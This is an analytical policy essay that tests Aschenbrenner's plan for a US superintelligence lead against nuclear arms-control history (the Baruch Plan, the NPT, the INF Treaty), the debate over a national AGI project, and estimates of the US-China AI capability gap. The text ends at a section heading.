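His plan depends on two offers, and the nuclear record is very different for each. The benefit-sharing offer has to persuade countries without superintelligence not to acquire it, and the offer to China has to persuade the main rival to stop pursuing it. The table shows who led in each of the main precedents, when the offer came and what the other side did.

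| Agreement or offer | Who led | When the offer came | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Britain in ships afloat, the United States in capacity to build | Before the United States had finished its planned fleet | Limits on battleships lasted until Japan left at the end of 1936 |
| Quebec Agreement, 1943 | The United States, over its ally Britain | Before anyone had a bomb | Congress ended the sharing in 1946; Britain tested its own bomb in 1952 |
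| Baruch Plan, 1946 | The United States, as sole owner of the bomb | Three years before the first Soviet test | Moscow refused |
| Atoms for Peace, 1953, and the IAEA, 1957 | The United States in numbers, but Moscow had the bomb | Four years after the first Soviet test | Civilian technology spread quickly, under weak controls |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The United States in numbers, but each superpower could devastate the other | After five countries had tested bombs | Most countries stayed without the bomb; China joined in 1992 |
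| NATO's dual-track decision, 1979 | The Soviet Union, in medium-range missiles in Europe | Together with the decision to deploy American missiles | Both sides scrapped such missiles under the INF Treaty of 1987 |

### The years of monopoly

Britain began the first concerted effort to build an atomic bomb, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, but it had more pressing wartime needs and became the junior partner in the American Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner wants a pact among democracies similar to the Quebec Agreement, which set the terms of that partnership, partly because allies would provide what Situational Awareness calls "helpful checks and balances" on the use of superintelligence. But in 1946 Congress passed an Atomic Energy Act that cut off nearly all sharing with foreign countries, and most of the members who voted for it had never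 heard of the Quebec Agreement. In January 1948 Britain also gave up its check on American use of the bomb, the right to be consulted first. This history suggests that a leader may not keep its promises to a partner it no longer needs, though a pact between allies is poor evidence about rivals.

The closest precedent for the China offer is the Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed while it had the bomb and the Soviet Union did not. The plan began with a State Department committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Their consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, reported in March 1946 that inspections alone would not be enough. They wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a weapon. The authority would spread these plants among several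 countries in a "strategic balance", so that no country would have a large lead if the arrangement collapsed. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes in its history of the episode that the consultants relied on openness and Soviet cooperation for enforcement, rather than immediate punishment.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, made the plan much tougher. His speech presenting it on 14 June 1946 offered a choice "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). Baruch's version abolished the Security Council veto in atomic matters and threatened violators with swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack. It would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Zaidi and Dafoe call this order a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have stopped partway through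 without losing much, after Moscow had revealed its secrets.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with a plan that reversed the order. All countries would destroy their bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, each would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. In December, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe find that the American administration had given up any hope of agreement by the middle of 1946, and that both governments kept negotiating largely for propaganda.

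Moscow's refusal seems to count against the plan, but Aschenbrenner's defenders can fairly reply that the United States never had a decisive advantage between 1945 and 1949. It had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon concluded that even a successful atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Washington also did not use its bombs to force Moscow to sign, although some Americans proposed attacking Soviet nuclear sites. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, first took a hard line but accepted a more cooperative approach in late 1945 after finding that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations.

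Stalin also had no reason in 1946 to think he had lost. He had spies and his own bomb program, and Washington's science advisers had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The offer to China, by contrast, depends on a rival that knows it cannot win.

This reply defends Aschenbrenner's plan against the Baruch precedent, but it also leaves the plan without historical support. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, twice as long as his example of a healthy lead. If it was not decisive, no nuclear power has ever offered terms to its main rival from a decisive position, and nobody knows how the rival would respond. Aschenbrenner could answer that two years in an intelligence explosion would be worth decades of ordinary progress. He may be right, but the history of nuclear weapons cannot confirm a forecast about AI.

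Zaidi and Dafoe warn against drawing much from the outcome of a single case. They think the negotiations would have failed for any of several reasons, including mistrust that had been growing since early 1945 and conflicting interests around the world. The change in the American terms is more informative. Oppenheimer's group tried to protect every country against a collapse of the agreement, whereas Baruch mainly protected the United States. A government that is far ahead is in a position to ask its rival to take the first risk, and its own officials will press it to do so. If anything, a decisive lead in superintelligence would strengthen this temptation.

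### Did Atoms for Peace work?

The UN commission dissolved in 1952, having achieved nothing. In *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), the blogger Signore Galilei tentatively concludes from this that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single monopoly on a dangerous technology. The US government then tried a partial approach. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN in December 1953, President Eisenhower addressed both the danger of nuclear war and the spread of the bomb to more countries, as Nephew and Bowen explain in *Updating the 'Atoms for Peace' bargain for the new nuclear age* (2025).

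Eisenhower made his proposal four years after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. The United States had perhaps ten times as many bombs, but it could no longer expect to escape an atomic war unharmed. He proposed that the governments with nuclear material each give some of it to an international agency for peaceful use, and said the Soviet Union had to be one of them. The Soviet Union became a founding member of that agency, the IAEA, in 1957. Aschenbrenner's model for bringing other countries under an American-led regime therefore began with the United States inviting its main rival to help run the agency.

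The exchange was also looser than he suggests. The United States began supplying research reactors and training in the mid-1950s, well before most recipients had made any general promise to forgo nuclear weapons and about 15 years before much of the nonproliferation regime existed. *Preventing an Era of Nuclear Anarchy* (2025), a report by a bipartisan task force of former American officials and scholars, says that the early guardrails against misuse were weak and that policymakers in the mid-1960s "essentially started from scratch".

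India's case showed the risk of sharing nuclear technology for peaceful use. In the 1950s Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water to run it, in return for assurances that India would use them only for peaceful purposes. India extracted plutonium from the reactor's fuel and used it in a nuclear explosion in May 1974. It called the device a peaceful explosive, and the early agreements had not clearly ruled out such devices. Countries that exported nuclear technology responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate tighter controls on their sales.

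Political scientists disagree about whether India was typical. Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) and found that countries that received peaceful assistance were more likely to start weapons programs and to acquire the bomb, especially if they also faced military threats. He argues that assistance trains experts and lowers the cost of a weapons program, which makes it easier for leaders who later feel threatened to build the bomb. Matthew Kroenig, in *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), attributes the danger to a narrower class of help, such as bomb designs and plants that produce weapons material.

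Nicholas Miller reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), which argues that people have exaggerated the link between nuclear energy and the bomb. He accepts that a civilian program makes a country more technically able to build weapons. But the program also attracts attention, which makes a secret weapons program easier to discover, and a country that depends on foreign fuel and equipment has more to lose from sanctions.

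These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Fuhrmann counted all kinds of agreements, including those for research and training, while Miller studied nuclear energy programs. India got its plutonium from a research reactor under loose early terms, and its position differed from that of a country with a large power industry, regular inspections and imported fuel. Assistance probably restrained countries best when the supplier could still withdraw something they needed.

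For superintelligence, this would favor giving other countries access to systems that run on American computers over giving them copies of the models. The United States could cut off access if a country broke its promises, as a supplier can stop shipping fuel. It could not take back a copied model, which the recipient might also use for its own AI research. The plan in Situational Awareness includes sharing "the peaceful benefits" but does not specify which arrangement to use. Countries that accepted access alone would depend on the United States for their most important technology, and many might refuse for that reason.

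### The treaty that two rivals wrote

China tested its first bomb in October 1964 and became the fifth nuclear power. The US government had not yet agreed on whether to oppose every new nuclear state, since a friendly country's bomb might be useful. President Johnson gave the question to a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense. Its members argued at length but concluded unanimously that the further spread of the bomb, even to friendly countries, would harm American interests. American and Soviet diplomats then negotiated much of the Non-Proliferation Treaty between themselves. In August 1967 they submitted identical drafts to the disarmament conference in Geneva, and the treaty opened for signature the following July.

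Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, use a model of three groups of countries to explain why two enemies would write a treaty together. Most governments would rather live in a world with few nuclear powers, and they will give up the bomb if they expect their neighbors to do the same. A few want it regardless, so the superpowers have to coerce them together. This is feasible because there are so few holdouts, but if only one superpower put pressure on its friends, it would bear the whole burden and the other could take advantage.

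Coe and Vaynman tested the theory by examining how the superpowers reacted in a set of cases where countries failed to join or obey the treaty. They conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation, which earlier studies had doubted. They attribute the superpowers' change of mind to trouble with newly nuclear allies, as France had become a difficult member of NATO and China had quarreled with Moscow.

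In Maddux and Macdonald (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, a collection of reviews by several scholars, the historian Leopoldo Nuti rejects that part of the explanation. He argues that the main cause was the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike the United States. In the late 1950s, when American territory was still fairly safe, the United States cared more about strengthening NATO and began sharing nuclear weapons with its allies. In 1960 a congressional committee inspected American bases in Europe and found that American control over some of the weapons had become dangerously weak. Once the Soviet Union could hit American cities, preventing a war mattered more to the United States than pleasing allies, and it wanted as few governments as possible to be able to use nuclear weapons. Nuti also thinks that the Soviet Union worried mainly about a West German bomb, and much less about China's.

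His account does more damage to Aschenbrenner's argument, because it implies that the United States took nonproliferation more seriously as its lead shrank. Coe and Vaynman's theory doesn't help Aschenbrenner much either. In it, the regime works because two rivals enforce it, and there is no obvious role for a single winner.

The treaty's results are still impressive. It has more than 190 parties, and of the nine countries that have nuclear weapons today, only North Korea acquired them in the past 25 years. American pressure and persuasion helped turn West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan away from the bomb, according to the scholarship that Bell et al. (2023) summarize in *The Washington Quarterly*. Aschenbrenner is right that American military power was essential to this, but it served mostly to protect countries. The task force puts security guarantees first among the methods that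 worked. An ally under American nuclear protection had less need for its own bomb, and Washington could threaten to withdraw that protection if the ally tried to build one.

Washington did not always put nonproliferation first. After Israel, South Africa and Pakistan built nuclear weapons, American officials often settled for persuading them not to test or display the weapons. When Washington wanted Pakistan's help at the end of the 1970s, Harold Brown, President Carter's secretary of defense, said of American objections to Pakistan's nuclear program that "we will now set that aside for the time being." The reviewer Hal Brands cites this remark as a reason to doubt that American opposition was constant. A leading country will sometimes overlook a violation because it also has to fight wars and keep allies.

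The main rivals gave up very little. The treaty let the Soviet Union keep its arsenal, which went on growing for years. China denounced the treaty as discriminatory and didn't join until 1992, 28 years after its first test. It joined as one of five recognized nuclear powers and kept all its weapons. It also stayed out of the agreements that limited American and Soviet forces, as Ariel Petrovics describes in the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). Beijing argued that its forces were too small and too backward to count. It now has a much larger arsenal and still refuses to negotiate limits. Atoms for Peace and the treaty may have achieved other things, but they did not stop the nuclear program of China, the country Aschenbrenner most wants to stop.

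### Negotiating from strength

Besides the nuclear bargain, the case for dealing from a lead rests on the belief, held by many people in Washington, that a government should build up its strength before it negotiates. The idea comes largely from Dean Acheson, who argued as secretary of state in early 1950 that useful agreements with Moscow would have to wait until the West had created "situations of strength". The Soviet test had ended the American nuclear monopoly only months before, and four years had passed since his own committee proposed international control of atomic energy.

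The Australian scholar Coral Bell's book on the slogan, *Negotiation from Strength* (1962), follows Western policy towards Moscow through the 1950s. The decade illustrates a problem of timing. A government that feels weak wants to postpone talks until it is stronger, but once it feels strong, it sees less need to make concessions. Meanwhile the other side is arming too. The American stockpile grew from just over 100 bombs in 1949 to more than 10,000 in 1959, yet the United States was far more vulnerable by the end of the decade. Aschenbrenner's plan would avoid this problem only if the lead kept growing while Washington waited, and if American leaders could recognize the right moment for a deal and still wanted one.

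Strength did help in two negotiations. At the Washington conference of 1921 and 1922, Britain still had the largest navy, but the First World War had left it deeply in debt, and the United States was building a fleet that neither Britain nor Japan could afford to match. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the conference by offering to scrap 30 American battleships and battlecruisers, many of them unfinished, if the others made cuts too. The treaty fixed the capital ships of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3. Japan had wanted a larger share, but accepted this one along with a promise from the United States and Britain not to build new fortifications at most of their western Pacific bases.

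Aschenbrenner's complaint that this treaty was destabilizing has some merit, since the navies went on competing in cruisers, and Japanese officers who resented the ratio used it against politicians who favored cooperation. But the treaty limited battleships for 14 years, and without it the three countries would probably have raced sooner. It is also an awkward precedent for his plan. Hughes bargained with a lead the United States had not yet built, and he accepted equality with Britain rather than insisting on first place. Japan eventually found a ratio of five to three intolerable, and Aschenbrenner's limit on Chinese computing power would be far more unequal.

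The INF Treaty is the best case for negotiating from strength. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could hit any capital in Western Europe, and NATO had no equivalent on land. In December 1979 the alliance made its dual-track decision to deploy 572 American missiles in Europe from 1983 and meanwhile offer Moscow talks on limiting such weapons. Two years later President Reagan proposed that neither side have any. The Soviet delegates walked out when the first American missiles arrived in November 1983, but the two governments resumed talks in 1985. In December 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and each side's inspectors visited the other's bases.

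Supporters of negotiating from strength can fairly argue that Moscow was unlikely to scrap its SS-20s without getting something in return, and that a Western freeze in 1982, which millions of protesters wanted, would have left those missiles in place. Others give more credit to Gorbachev, who needed relief from military spending and who in February 1987 dropped his demand that the United States also restrict its missile defense research. Both explanations are probably needed. The American missiles were not enough by themselves, since the Soviet leadership rejected the same basic offer for years after they arrived, but their removal was something Gorbachev could get in exchange for the SS-20s.

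NATO's approach differed from Aschenbrenner's sequence in timing and aim. The alliance announced the offer and the deployment together, four years before the first missiles were in place, so Moscow knew from the start how to avoid the deployment. NATO was also trying to close a gap rather than build a lead. The United States and the Soviet Union both kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so this was the stable kind of arms control that Aschenbrenner doubts could work for superintelligence.

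### What carries over to AI

The nuclear record supports the benefit-sharing offer more than the China offer. A powerful country can persuade many others to do without a dangerous technology if it gives them something they value and can punish the few that cheat. But the benefit-sharing offer would still need changes, because Aschenbrenner's plan pledges not to attack other countries with superintelligence but doesn't pledge to defend them against anyone else who has it. Protection was what many potential nuclear powers wanted most. Japan or South Korea would presumably ask for a guarantee of protection before giving up their own projects if neighboring China had advanced AI.

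AI will also be harder to withhold than the bomb was. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that governments controlled early nuclear technology and its economic value was still uncertain, whereas private companies already sell AI around the world and the barriers to developing it are lower. On Coe and Vaynman's theory, the superpowers could police the holdouts because most countries did not much want the bomb. If most countries want powerful AI for their economies, there may be too many holdouts to police, unless the shared benefits are almost as good as having their own system.

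China's cooperation matters for this part of the plan too. Sanctions hurt more when every large economy applies them, and offers of help are more attractive when several suppliers back them, as Petrovics argues from the cases of Libya, Iran and North Korea. China and Russia once supported the pressure on North Korea but now obstruct it, so the United States has much less influence there. If China had not accepted American terms, it could do the same with AI by selling chips and models to any government the United States was trying to restrain.

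Aschenbrenner's best answer is that a country with superintelligence would not need a partner, because it could find and disable secret projects itself and China could not stop it. If the advantage is that large, the United States could enforce the regime alone, which it has never managed to do with nuclear weapons. But if the advantage is smaller, the United States will need China's help with third countries, as it once needed the Soviet Union's, and would have to ask for it after years of trying to make China lose.

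## Could a national project give the United States the lead the plan needs?

Aschenbrenner's plan depends on the United States getting well ahead of China, and he does not think private companies can achieve that. In Situational Awareness, he calls for a government-led project that would keep spies out, pool the country's chips and scientists, put superintelligence under a lawful chain of command, and let the laboratories slow down together.

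### Why Aschenbrenner wants a government project

He thinks security alone would justify a national project. He argues that if Chinese intelligence made an American model its top target, no private company could prevent the theft without help from the American intelligence agencies. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a similar finding from RAND, a research organization that works largely for the US government. RAND found that without government help, it may be impossible to stop a determined state from stealing a model.

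The project would also combine the scientists and chips that American companies now compete for. Aschenbrenner imagines a core team of a few hundred researchers.

Aschenbrenner argues for government command by comparing superintelligence with nuclear weapons, which no democracy would let a company's chief executive own. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have kept American military power in check for more than two centuries. He says the AI companies' own safeguards failed the first time anyone tested them. He presumably means OpenAI's board, which fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days.

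Slowing down together matters most for the rest of the plan, because a healthy lead is useful only if somebody can use it to slow down for safety. A company that stopped on its own would lose ground to the others. Aschenbrenner thinks regulators would be too slow to help during an intelligence explosion, when the situation could change every week. He imagines that safety tests give ambiguous results and a leader wants to delay the next training run by three months, just as intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the current model. Somebody with the authority to act would have to weigh both dangers at once.

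Aschenbrenner is not confident that a government would run such a project well. After Einstein warned President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000, and for months in 1941 an American committee ignored a British report that a bomb was feasible. Aschenbrenner expects a similarly late and clumsy start this time. The Manhattan Project's late start did not lose the race because Germany never came close to a bomb, but a similar start could erase a lead of only months.

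### The case for keeping several projects

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue against a merger in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they call a rough research note. They tentatively conclude that a merger would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate too much power. They also doubt that it would increase the American lead.

A merged project could train larger models, and a country that is further ahead has less need to race. But Beijing might respond by merging its own laboratories, perhaps more efficiently than the United States. It might also try harder to steal the results, or blockade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. The American project could also lose time to bureaucracy, and it would no longer have competitors pushing it to innovate. Hadshar and Davidson do not claim to know which effects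 would be larger.

They also point out that merging the laboratories to beat China might make it politically harder for the government to pause, even with a bigger lead. This is a serious problem for a plan that depends on being able to pause. Congress would be funding the project on the argument that a few months could decide the world's future, and anyone who proposed a delay would have to argue against that.

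The security case for a single project is also uncertain. One project would have fewer systems to protect and better help from the government. But it would be a more tempting target, and a very large project might have as many people and buildings to guard as the separate companies did. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that the government could instead provide or require strong security at several companies. A central body could also require companies to get approval before training a much more capable model, which would allow a coordinated slowdown without a merger.

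The two sides agree more than their conclusions suggest. Hadshar and Davidson list defense contracting as a way for the government to be heavily involved without centralizing, and Aschenbrenner describes it as a likely form for The Project. They mainly disagree about whether to merge the research teams and the chips. Of Aschenbrenner's four aims, only pooling clearly requires a merger.

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a merger is wise and asks how to make one safer. She wants Congress to give a board of technical experts legal power to block the training of new models. Staff as well as leaders could call an emergency pause, and the developers would have to make a case for safety at fixed checkpoints. The project's leaders could still give up the race if they found they could not control what they were building.

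These checks would have to be fast. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote, OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests each time effective computing power doubled. Aschenbrenner puts current growth at tenfold a year, which means a doubling about every three and a half months. In the intelligence explosion he predicts, computing power would grow by five orders of magnitude in a year and double about every three weeks.

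### What exists so far

The United States had not formed a merged superintelligence project as of October 2026. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the best-known official call for one in November 2024. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes its recommendation of a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. Congress has not created such a program.

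In April 2025 the consulting firm Gladstone AI published *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a study of what a national project would need. It examines weaknesses in data centers and their supply chains, the vetting of laboratory staff, and defenses against hacking. It also considers who should own, fund and command the project.

The federal government has since taken several smaller steps. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to begin the Genesis Mission, which connects government supercomputers and scientific data to speed up research with AI. The order compared the mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, but it left the AI companies separate. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated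 Press described it as self-policing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Days later Trump chose Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026).

Such an office could grow into something like The Project, which Aschenbrenner did not expect before late 2026. But the companies still compete with one another, and *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* notes that Washington's looser export controls conflict with the security response he predicted.

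### How far ahead is the United States?

The most direct measure of the US lead comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many tests of AI ability into a single score. Every model to take the top score since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Other comparisons give similar figures. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight (downloadable) models, many of them Chinese, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. As of October 2026, Epoch AI's running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, gives a lag of six to seven months on hacking and other cyber tasks.

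The index also allows a comparison between these gaps and the two years in Aschenbrenner's example. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Rounding that to 15, two years corresponds to 30 points and four months to 5. Thirty points is the difference between the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in November 2024 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which it released in April 2026.

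| Comparison | Lag in months | Points at 15 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's example of a healthy lead | 24 | 30 |
| Chinese models since 2023, average (Epoch AI) | 7 | 9 |
| Open models since January 2026, average (Epoch AI) | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 (CAISI) | 8 | 10 |

Epoch itself measures the gap between open and closed models as 8 points rather than 5. The figures differ because the top score jumps with each release instead of rising steadily. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Three days after Kimi's release, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, nearly 8 points more than Kimi. A gap of that size would normally take more than six months to close, so four months probably understates the lead.

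A Chinese laboratory that stays seven months behind is also further behind in ability than it would have been in 2023, because AI is now improving faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before.

These measures all only approximate the lead that the plan needs. Some open models are American, and Chinese companies keep some of their best models closed. Outsiders cannot test the companies' unreleased systems. The tests also measure coding, mathematics and general reasoning, whereas the plan depends on who could automate AI research first and turn the results into weapons.

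Some of the tests probably make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones that developers cannot prepare for, and finds that the public tests may understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch's four months gives eight, the same as CAISI's figure. The newsletter Interconnects objects that CAISI's result depends heavily on its choice of tests, and that both CAISI and Epoch give models simpler tools than the models were trained to use. In a tracker from SPAR, an AI safety research program, the measured gap varies nearly fivefold between metrics.

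Newer Chinese models have renewed the dispute. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. By Moonshot's own figures, it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, can do many of the coding tasks from which Anthropic made its fortune.

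The United States is clearly ahead, but by less than two years on all of these averages. Even doubled, the average Chinese lag would be only 14 months. There is also little sign that the lead is growing. In June 2024 Aschenbrenner noted that a Chinese model had matched GPT-4 more than a year after its release, a longer lag than most of the recent estimates.

### What a two-year lead would require

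Aschenbrenner's own figures allow a rough estimate of the advantage that the United States would need. If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, a country with F times as much of it as its rival is ahead by

lead in years = log₁₀ F.

If growth stays near its present rate, a fivefold advantage gives a lead of about eight months, and a two-year lead requires a hundredfold advantage. This estimate applies only before an intelligence explosion, but the United States would have to build its lead in that period.

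The American advantage in chips could provide part of the lead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening controls on advanced chip sales and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models. Anthropic competes with those companies and would benefit from both policies, but others can check its figures. The paper cites a forecast that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites an estimate that with stricter controls the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

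An elevenfold advantage gives a lead of about a year. For a two-year lead, the United States would need a hundredfold advantage, which would also require algorithms about nine times as efficient as China's. That is close to the lower end of Aschenbrenner's guess of 10 to 100 times, so by this estimate a two-year lead is possible. But it would need both strict chip controls and secret algorithms. If China stole the algorithms, the lead would shrink to about a year.

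The American lead would also depend on how each country divided its chips. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, tries to explain why China might be only three to six months behind when America has five times as much computing power. It estimates that Google has about 15 percent of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent, and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. In its scenario, China has 15 percent and puts two-thirds of that, or 10 percent of the world's total, into one national effort, which would match or exceed OpenAI's share. If the United States also pooled two-thirds of its chips, it would regain its fivefold advantage. An American merger would therefore increase the lead most if China did not respond with its own.

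#### Chips and electricity

In the China chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expected electricity to limit the largest training clusters more than chips would. In a decade, China had added about as much generating capacity as the total capacity of the United States. It could also make 7-nanometer chips, the generation Nvidia used for its A100, and he thought there was a reasonable chance it could mass-produce them within a few years.

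So far China has had fewer chips than Aschenbrenner expected, though he did call production volume a critical open question. Anthropic says Chinese factories still lack the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, and cannot make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. China's surplus of electricity will matter much more if its factories improve or American controls weaken.

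Chinese companies also get American chips despite the controls. Federal prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centers. They can do this because American law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close this gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill as of May, according to Anthropic.

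#### Copying and theft

A company can copy some of a model's abilities without stealing the model, by asking it a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. This technique is called distillation. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories do this through thousands of fraudulent accounts and that it is one of the main ways they keep up, though Anthropic also credits their talented researchers. Nobody outside those laboratories can say how many months distillation saves them.

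The strict security Aschenbrenner recommends would not prevent distillation as long as American companies sold access to their best models. The Project could keep its strongest systems for itself, but companies would then lose income that helps pay for the chips. If it sold access to weaker versions, China could distill those and stay closer behind than it would if the Project sold no access at all.

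Algorithms are harder to protect than models because, as RAND explains, knowledge of them is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Aschenbrenner writes in a footnote that the key recipe for training a model could be passed on in an hour-long phone call. A merged project might make this worse, since each cleared researcher could know the best ideas of several former competitors.

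Strong security would also use up some of the lead it protects. *Implications of the AI security gap* argues that AI companies are far from being able to resist a major government, and that getting there would slow their research a lot. A six-month delay would be worth it if it prevented a theft that would have shortened the lead by a year. If the important secrets had already leaked, the same delay would bring much less benefit.

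#### China's own effort

Aschenbrenner expected "a full-throated Chinese AGI effort" once AI revenues and abilities made the stakes obvious. This forecast is about half right so far. Anthropic says Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, that the Chinese military uses DeepSeek's models, and that China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded labs near the frontier.

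But there is no public evidence that Beijing has merged its laboratories or pooled their chips for a race to superintelligence. Its AI+ Initiative is mostly about using AI throughout the economy and government, and also gives high priority to robots. China is therefore seven or eight months behind without yet having made its greatest effort, and an American national project might persuade it to make that effort.

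### How would anyone know that the race was over?

The plan delays the offer to China until an American win is clear, but the measures available now could not show this. Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which covers about nine months of progress, and the top of the range nearly reaches Epoch's central estimate for GPT-5.5 Pro. Some of the error may be common to both models, in which case Epoch's estimate of the gap between them is more precise than its estimate of either score. Even so, if a lead of a few months can be decisive, the error may be as large as that lead.

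More testing would solve only part of the problem, because calling a lead decisive also means predicting that the rival cannot catch up. A government would have to judge the rival's future chip supply, its unreleased models and its chances of stealing what it lacks. China could be two years behind and still reasonably believe it could catch up if it had a spy in the right laboratory.

Secrecy would make it harder for China to recognize the American lead. In the estimate above, about half of a two-year lead comes from chips and half from algorithms. China could judge the American advantage in chips from satellite images, sales figures and power use. It could not see the advantage in algorithms, because that advantage depends on The Project keeping them secret.

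The United States could demonstrate what its systems can do, but that has drawbacks too. If Chinese experts could test the best model at length, they could use its answers to train their own. If American officials showed that the model could break into Chinese military networks, Chinese engineers would fix the weaknesses. A scientific breakthrough would be safer to reveal, but it would be weak evidence of who would win a war.

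Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War shows how badly governments can misjudge a technological lead. Before the war, many American officials and analysts expected thousands of coalition deaths, but by his count there were 292. The coalition did not know how large its advantage was until it fought, and evidently neither did Iraq's leaders.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a national project include a division to track rivals' progress and prepare for emergencies, such as the theft of a model or a rival reaching AGI. The division would help Washington estimate the gap with China, but Beijing would have little reason to trust its conclusions.

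The race may also never end. Anthropic supports a large American lead but says "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and expects a continuing contest for advantage. Aschenbrenner could reply that an intelligence explosion would be the finish line, since the first country to complete one could gain a permanent lead. But an offer meant to prevent a last Chinese attempt at sabotage would come too late by then.

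If the United States made the offer earlier, it would be relying on a lead that China had reason to think was temporary. Since 2023, the gap on Epoch's index has ranged from four to 14 months, so Chinese leaders who were 14 months behind could remember that China had narrowed the gap before.

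## Would China attack or sabotage the project before any offer came?

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects the years around superintelligence to be dangerous well before anyone negotiates, and warns that, at least at first, "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous." He explains in a footnote that several countries will be racing, and that for a limited time those behind will still be able to disable the leader's computing clusters. They will permanently lose that chance once the leader has used superintelligence to build something like an impenetrable missile defense.

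The offer to China is partly meant to prevent such an attack, but it comes once an American victory is clear. The temptation to attack is strongest earlier, while an attack could still change the result. Chinese leaders who saw their chance of winning shrink would have to decide what to do before Washington had promised them anything.

Until an offer is made, Aschenbrenner relies on defense. He writes in the essay's chapter on The Project that the United States must protect its data centers against sabotage "or outright attack", and that whoever runs the effort will have to "fend off all-out attacks by the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. He doesn't explain how. He also sees a real chance that the final stage of the race will take place during a world war, but has no plan for that case.

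### Three ways to race without a war

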